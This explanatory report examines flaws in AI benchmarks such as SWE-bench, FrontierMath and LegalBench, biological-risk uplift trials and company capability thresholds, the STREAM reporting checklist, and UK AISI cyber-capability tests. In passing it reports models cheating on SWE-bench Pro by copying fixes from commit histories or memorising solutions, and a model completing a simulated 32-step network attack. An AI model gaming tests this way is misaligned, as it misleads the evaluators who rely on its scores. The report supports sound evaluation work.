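| All 82 | 77% |

A model in the first row solves almost all of the sound tasks and one in the last row fails nearly a quarter of them, but both would have the same score on a leaderboard.

The limit of 83.6% is approximate. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a skilled programmer might pass a few of them, which would raise the limit. The limit would be lower if the other 362 tasks include some with overly strict tests, which o3 may have passed because it remembered the original fix.

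Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that policymakers often cite, describes scores on SWE-bench Verified as "nearly 100%". If this means that a model solved nearly all 500 tasks, it would have had to pass nearly all of the faulty ones, which would suggest memorised solutions more than skill. The score would also be far above the best one OpenAI gave in February. The percentage might instead be relative to a human baseline, and readers who see it in a policy paper would need to know which is meant.

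Overly strict tests make models look weaker than they are, while contamination makes them look stronger. Underestimating ability is the more dangerous error when a company has promised safeguards for models above a certain level of ability. OpenAI's evidence suggests that the two faults interact, since a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the unstated details that the tests require.

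### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and then retracted

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's probes had found fewer signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI had not yet audited the SWE-bench Pro tasks the way it had just audited those in SWE-bench Verified.

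A critic published an audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong the next day. The critic had checked 100 randomly chosen tasks, partly with Claude's help, and found that many of the tests were too lenient. One task asks for a change that lets people register on a website with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Some tests were also wrong. In a tool called flipt, the operator "is not one of" at first behaved exactly like "is one of". The programmers later fixed this, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

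OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 had often failed, so it was unlikely to find lenient tests, which let wrong solutions pass. The critic found such tests quickly by sampling at random.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, four and a half months after making it. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For the audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI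 estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The share of broken tasks doesn't translate directly into a maximum score, because this time OpenAI looked for lenient tests as well as strict ones. Lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without those tasks, the share likely to reject correct work was 23% to 25% across the two reviews, which implies a maximum score of 75% to 77% for a model that can't guess the hidden requirements. The best score was already higher, which may be because some models guessed well or remembered the fixes, or because the reviewers were too harsh in places. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from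 the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

No independent check of OpenAI's audit is known. The nearest thing is an audit of all of SWE-bench Pro by a commenter on the LessWrong post, who considered 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. That range is close to OpenAI's figure for strict or misleading tasks. The commenter had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

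An independent team should begin with the 445 tasks that OpenAI's filter did not flag, since nobody at OpenAI reviewed them in depth. If one in ten of them is also broken, the share of broken tasks would rise by about six percentage points. The team could also test how much the AI analysis influenced the engineers, who formed a first judgement without it but could consult it before they chose a label. OpenAI also writes that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, yet the engineers counted only 249 of the 286 flagged tasks as broken. OpenAI may have meant only the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, but it doesn't explain the difference.

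### FrontierMath's wrong answers

The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems written by professional mathematicians. The first version grew to 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 in Tier 4, which covers research mathematics. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit.

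If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, models that solve the problem don't get the point, and a mistake in the question can have the same effect. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered an error in one of its public sample problems and found that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records two faults in Tier 4 that Epoch corrected that month. One was in the grading program, so Epoch regraded the old answers, and five versions of OpenAI's models gained a point. The other was in the question, so Epoch had to rerun every model that had scored above 10%, and two of them solved the corrected problem.

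Epoch at first thought such errors were rare. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of these flags were valid. People then checked the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

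The new error rate undermines Epoch's earlier conclusion about the limits of AI models. Epoch had estimated that models could solve fewer than 70% of the problems, including 57% they had already solved. It allowed 10% for errors, which left 20% as probably too hard. But if 42% of the problems had errors, none are left over to count as too hard, because 70% and 42% add up to more than 100%. Models may have passed some of the faulty problems, since not every error changes the answer. Even so, many of the problems that looked too hard for AI probably had the wrong answer on file.

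Scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch announcements reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The size of the increase is harder to establish. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by Digital Applied, a consultancy that sells model evaluations, compares scores from several websites. It reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the increase to the corrections.

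That explanation barely fits the numbers. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so GPT-5.5 went from about 17 of 48 problems to 29 or 30 of 41, a gain of 12 or 13. Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. The corrections could account for the whole gain only if the model had failed all 12 before, solved all 12 afterwards, and lost no points when Epoch removed seven other problems. Differences in settings, or luck, probably contributed. The same article gives a smaller rise for Google's AI co-mathematician, from 48% to 75.6%. That is a gain of about eight problems, which is easier to attribute to the corrections.

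A stable ranking is enough for choosing the best model, but a rule that applies above a fixed score, as a benchmark-based test in EU law might, depends on the scores themselves. Correcting the benchmark could push a model over the threshold even though the model had not changed.

Some of Epoch's scores also reflected failures unrelated to mathematics. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch's procedure generally marked such problems as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%. Alongside the score, Epoch disclosed the errors and said that xAI had paid for the evaluation.

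### Who could have checked FrontierMath

Epoch keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private to stop developers from training on it, so outsiders could not download and read most of the problems, as the critic of SWE-bench Pro could with its tasks. Besides Epoch and the mathematicians who had worked on the problems, the only organisation with broad access to the answers was OpenAI, which had paid for them.

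OpenAI commissioned and owned FrontierMath's 300 core problems and had access to the questions and solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The exception was a set of 50 problems, unfinished when Epoch wrote, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. An outside auditor would therefore have needed the consent of OpenAI, whose models the benchmark ranked, to see the problems.

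Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the funding. It disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them only later, after questions from contributors and the public. Many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement when they wrote their problems. Epoch acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor, and promised to inform contributors in advance from then on.

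The dispute grew sharper because OpenAI had announced a FrontierMath score of more than 25% for o3, when most rival models scored around 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch ran its own test of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the two tests differed. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version on 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Epoch added that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power. Digital Applied mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, but outsiders can't verify that it complied.

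Epoch deserves credit for publishing an error rate that reflected badly on its own benchmark, and for keeping a public log of changes. But the corrected version came about 19 months after the launch.

### Looking for faults across many benchmarks

SWE-bench and FrontierMath do not appear to be unusual in having faulty tasks. But the broad review by Bean and colleagues could not have found faults like these, because it relied on the papers that introduced the 445 benchmarks it covered. A reader can't tell from a benchmark's paper that a test depends on a function name missing from the question.

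*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined the tasks and code of nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules, such as tax law or company policy. Its most dramatic finding was that the scoring program for 96 tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, deleted decimal points before reading numbers. If the right answer was $259,487 and a model wrote $259,487.13, the program read $25,948,713 and marked the answer wrong. When Xiao and Cai repaired the program and rescored the same answers, the share marked correct rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

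Xiao and Cai also found faults that work in a model's favour. In a simulated office, one task requires the model to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budget covers it. Xiao and Cai sent replies with the right costs but the wrong conclusion about the budget, and the scoring program gave them full marks. In a scheduling task that allows at most one hour between requests, the program allowed 24 hours. One tax program counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, but the total exemption was still correct because the two mistakes cancelled out.

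Xiao and Cai warn that many of their findings are selected cases, which can't be used to estimate how common such errors are in a benchmark. They also separate faults that can be fixed by rescoring old answers from faults in the question, which require a new run. Epoch faced both kinds in January 2026. Anyone citing an old score can update it easily in the first case, but in the second they must wait for someone to test the model again, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

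Reading every task is slow. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Stanford, proposes a statistical way to choose which questions to check. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do well on each question, so a question that strong models fail and weak models pass is suspicious. The method calculates several statistics of this kind from the models' recorded answers, and experts review the questions with the most unusual results. In trials on nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The method needs results from many models, and it has little evidence to use when every model fails a question, as may happen if the stored answer is wrong.

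### When the audit is wrong

Audits can contain mistakes of their own, and readers who see only the final figures may be unable to spot them. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented their own mistakes in auditing five safety benchmarks with two small open models. They used a common technique, making controlled edits to each question. Changing a question's layout shouldn't change a model's answer, but changing its meaning often should. If the answers don't follow this pattern, the benchmark may not measure what it is meant to measure.

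In one case, the code changed how the answer options were labelled, but the program that built the final question did not use that setting, so the models never saw the edits. For two benchmarks, every "edited" question was identical to the original, and an auditor who missed this would have reported that the models were perfectly stable. In another case, the program that extracted answers from a model's text could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong, so a change in the model's writing style could look like a change in its judgement.

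Li and colleagues also treated each question and its edited version as unrelated when they calculated uncertainty, which made the intervals too wide. Their summary score had a conceptual flaw too, because it rewarded models for changing their answers when the meaning changed. One of the five benchmarks tests for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer whichever group the question mentions.

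They introduced the fifth mistake while fixing the first. The new code retrieved probabilities for only each model's most likely next words. It treated any needed word missing from that list as having zero probability, so the measured effect of some edits became exactly zero. They noticed only because they inspected the raw probabilities after the rerun.

Their study is small, with 200 questions per benchmark, and they make no claim about how often other auditors make the same mistakes. Their list of mistakes also leaves out the problem in OpenAI's first audit, where choosing failed tasks to review hid the lenient tests. They propose six conditions that an audit should meet before its results are treated as firm evidence, including a check that the edits reached the model and an inspection of the raw output after every repair. None of their own ten results qualified, because they had not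 yet fully implemented two of the conditions.

People who review automated flags catch some false alarms. Xiao and Cai, for example, rejected a proposed correction to one benchmark because the original answer was right. But reviewers who read only flagged tasks cannot catch faults that the automated check misses. OpenAI's filter did not flag 445 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so the engineers never read them.

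## Biological risk estimates behind company thresholds

Developers cannot directly check whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they rely on indirect evidence: question sets, red-teaming by experts, and trials that measure uplift. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI help than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Question sets are cheap and quick but far removed from laboratory work. Trials in a real laboratory are much more realistic, but they take months.

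### Question sets, red-teaming and small trials

The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest language models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Biology novices who used language models scored 28% in a February 2026 study from Scale AI's research division. The study is probably *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, which is named in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

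The novices beat the experts but scored about half as high as the models alone. Newer models may explain part of that gap, and the novices may also have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. None of these scores measures uplift, which would require a comparison with similar novices who had only the internet.

The question format can also change the result. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the test that asked for a single correct choice. When SecureBio later asked for every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier format was saturated and had hidden the improvement.

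In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. They can follow up on vague answers, which a fixed question set doesn't allow, but the result is a judgement that depends on who the experts are. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports results from red-teaming, question sets, long virology tasks and an uplift trial. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4, so it released the model under stricter safeguards called ASL-3.

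The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of Anthropic's trial. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

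A trial with two groups of ten has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, at least about 1.3 standard deviations. A written plan also doesn't show whether its author could carry it out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, took part in a trial of 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

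All participants had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone, without protocols or technical help from staff, on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

The researchers registered the trial before it started, and their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know the groups either. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended, but they still didn't know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, was one of two funders with a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues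 state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions count as failures in these figures.

The AI group did better in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and progress further, even though it didn't help more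 of them finish.

### What nine completions can rule out

The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%. Three more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.38.

The researchers had planned for many more completions. They cite a companion study in which subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted the results.

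| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Both expected ratios are inside the confidence interval, so the trial doesn't rule out the relative benefit that the forecasters predicted. But it is strong evidence against the 27% success rate they predicted for people with AI. Four of 77 succeeded, and a standard confidence interval for that result ends at about 13%. This conclusion applies only to these models and tasks, and to people with eight weeks to learn.

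Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

After seeing the results, the researchers decided to fit a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

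Both intervals happen to end at 2.62, but they are for different effects. The one around 0.79 is for the whole core sequence and depends on nine people. The one around 1.42 is for a single hypothetical task, and much of the evidence for it comes from easier work such as cell culture, where 95 people succeeded. Hong and colleagues argue that their estimate makes average effects above about 2.6 per task unlikely and can be a basis for policy discussions. This limit depends on the model's assumptions about how the tasks are related. It also does not cover more skilled users or better tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

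The trial left out some of the work a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It also did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. These omissions made the trial easier than a real attempt, while the time limit and the ban on studying outside the sessions made it harder.

### Old models and wrong advice

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A trial of this size requires recruitment, eight weeks of laboratory work, blinded assessment and analysis, while developers release new models every few months.

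The age of the models matters because their mistakes may have caused some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND that used the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looked at choosing the right materials and method, a part of the cloning task that requires no manual skill.

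In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but many had also requested wrong ones. The notebooks show that only 33 people used the right materials in their final attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 21% (12 of 56) under the original coding, which suggested that most of the others lacked hands-on skill. It rises to 41% (12 of 29) if only people who used the right materials and a suitable method are counted. The higher figure is an upper estimate, because people who chose wrongly might have failed at the laboratory work anyway.

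Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might find more uplift, but the amount would also depend on how often people without AI choose the wrong materials. The wrong advice was visible only in the notebooks, not in the record of successes and failures.

Better models may not remove every obstacle. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Among participants with AI access, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users did no better at cell culture. To learn what a determined attacker could do, developers would need to test people with more practice using the models.

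### How OpenAI and Anthropic set their ratings

Developers have to decide on safeguards before a trial of this kind can produce results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main biological thresholds differ in wording and in the kind of attacker they describe.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" | Meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 |
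| Anthropic's CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having this capability in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 falls short |

ChatGPT agent can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold, but that it was activating the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI later gave the same reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High.

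*ChatGPT Agent*, a review on Zach Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch, notes that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous capability tests. OpenAI had described its models at the time of o3 as "on the cusp" of High, yet it treated ChatGPT agent as High three months later. The agent's access to tools may have contributed to the decision, but the test scores alone do not explain it. OpenAI was now prepared to act without proof that the model was dangerous. AI Lab Watch also points out that this was the first time OpenAI's safety case depended on its safeguards.

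NTI's *Risky Business* praises the rating as an example for other developers. The policy is sensible when the evidence is weak and the possible harm is severe, but it makes OpenAI's "High" rating a precaution taken without proof that the model is that capable. Fortune (2025) said the label meant that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

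As a precaution, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, and Anthropic applies the same expanded biological safeguards to it as to two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic bases its judgment that the model falls short of CB-2 on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests, and it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

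The Opus 5.5 rating therefore depends on Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". If that judgement was wrong, the Opus 5.5 rating is probably wrong too.

The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, the earlier wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. This appears to set a higher bar, because a model might help a team a great deal without being able to replace its best specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists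 an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes.

Outsiders can read the definitions, the conclusions and a description of the tests. The card for Mythos 5.1 separates automated tests relevant to CB-1 from those relevant to CB-2, and reports tests run by people separately. But Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, and the public version of its August risk report is redacted. The executive summaries of both September cards cite outside testing for the judgement about AI research but not for the one about biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators but doesn't link either to biology.

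Ratings that compare one model with another can be hard to follow, even for attentive readers. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, looked marginally better at virology than Mythos 5. He asked why Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, needed stricter biological filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. A virology score doesn't measure these weaknesses, though they might matter a great deal in a long project.

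### Do the reports support their conclusions?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025), Stein-Perlman accepts that a model with high scores might still be safe, but criticizes the companies for rarely explaining why they think so. On OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 did well on one that was close to saturation and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed the model below its High threshold and did not say what result would have led to a different classification.

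Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming, but gave results only for six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so that comparison favors the model.

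In 2025, Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4 was below its threshold and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objects that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. He also found that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, Anthropic omitted this and reported only that the models were below the threshold.

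His other main complaint is weak elicitation. The clearest examples come from tests of AI research. Anthropic scored one Claude model at 0.21 on a set of tasks where METR had obtained 0.51, though Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on another test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. AI Lab Watch calls such examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic check. The examples show that underestimates happen, but not how large the problem is in biology.

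Anthropic addresses part of this criticism in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1. It no longer claims that its leading models lack CB-1 capabilities, so the case for releasing them depends on how well the safeguards work. It also explains both levels in plain words and acknowledges uncertainty about CB-2. When a test of covert influence campaigns appeared saturated, Anthropic called the result inconclusive, a more careful reading than it gave the saturated biology test in 2025.

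The criticism still applies to CB-2. Comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is better than comparing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4, because Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the relevant threshold but could not do the same for Opus 4. But the executive summary for Opus 5.5 does not specify a result that would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion, so readers can follow the reasoning but can't tell how close the decision was.

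Developers have some good reasons to withhold detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, agree that publishing parts of a biological test could help malicious users or draw their attention to a dangerous idea. Publishing the questions also risks contamination. Commercial deadlines can limit reporting too, but they are a weaker excuse. None of these reasons explains leaving out the number of questions or the human scores, which are often available in the paper that introduced the test.

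McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show genuinely sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print the body's statement in the report. METR's review of OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models is a related example of outside scrutiny.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological question sets and similar benchmarks. It was written by a group from organisations including METR, SecureBio and Stanford, who consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 items, but some are alternatives, so no single test has to meet them all.

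| Part | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat in question; the results that would rule the capability in or out; an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions; their type and scoring method; how the marking criteria were written and checked |
| Grading by people | Who the graders were; how they worked; how often they agreed |
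| Grading by a model | Which model, with any changes to it; how it graded; whether anyone compared it with other graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test and any adjustments for them; the prompts, tools and other techniques |
| Performance | Averages, maximums or similar statistics; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
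| Human baseline | Who took the test and how they were recruited; their scores and any differences from the AI's test; how the testers got their best performance |
| If there is no human baseline | Why one would be unsuitable or impractical; another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would prove it wrong, and whether this was registered in advance; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

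Many of the items address problems in actual reports. In its Claude 4 card, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested simple recall or planning. The items on question type and baselines would have helped readers of the o3 and Gemini reports. The item on safeguards matters because a model that refuses to answer can look incapable until someone gets around its refusals. Stating the time allowed for interpretation would show whether anyone had time to act on a worrying result before release.

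Reed and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on STREAM, applied it to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them independently scored each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and all three then settled disagreements together. They invited the companies to comment before finalising the scores.

The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable items for its best-documented test. The corresponding figures were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reporting also varied within a single document, as the o3 report met only 8 of 22 items for another test. Reed and colleagues found at least one partially satisfactory example for 16 of 23 items across the three reports, so each company could improve by copying the others.

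No report even partially satisfied any of the remaining seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific findings that would prove its conclusion wrong. Stein-Perlman had also asked for the last of these, which would reveal little or nothing useful to an attacker.

All three reports were published before STREAM, so the scores do not show whether companies ignored it. Reed and colleagues also chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, and some other developers had published too little to score. A high score would not mean that a test is valid, because STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting.

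The first version of STREAM does not cover red-teaming or uplift trials, although McCaslin and colleagues include preliminary guidance on trials. A report could therefore satisfy every STREAM item for its question sets and still contain little information about the experts whose judgement might decide a CB-2 rating.

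## Government tests of cyber capability and of open-weight models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how quickly models are improving at cyberattacks. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also test open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Both compare these models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. People debating export controls and the risks of releasing model weights now often cite the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones.

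### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI's cyber estimate is a time horizon like METR's, but it covers hacking tasks and uses an 80% success rate. The tasks come from AISI's "narrow" cyber suite, where a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

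AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, which gives the time the horizon takes to double.

| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| May 2026 | No new estimate; two new models were well above both trends | – |

These revisions reflect new models that performed better than the old curve predicted, whereas METR's correction in March fixed a mistake. Part of the first change may also come from when the curve begins. The February trend starts in late 2024, when reasoning models emerged, but AISI's May post gives no starting date for the November trend.

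Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI writes that it cannot yet tell whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. To check whether the February estimate depended on any single model, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

That check does not cover the choice of tasks, which is the weaker part of the estimate. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has little data on how long people took to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from these tasks where either model would begin to fail.

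AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task also affects the results. In its longer tests, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve beyond that. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the measure usable and comparable over time, but the results understate what a well-funded attacker could do. They probably also understate the rate of progress, because recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A regulator who wants to know whether a model has passed a danger threshold would need a test without the limit.

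AISI points out that METR's results imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. METR uses different tasks, so this is useful support, but both institutions rely on estimates of how long tasks take humans for much of their data and could be making the same kind of error.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks it builds with deliberate weaknesses. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI counts how many steps it completes. There are no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so success shows only that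 it can attack a small, poorly protected network.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026. It did so in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the same model did so in six of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference.

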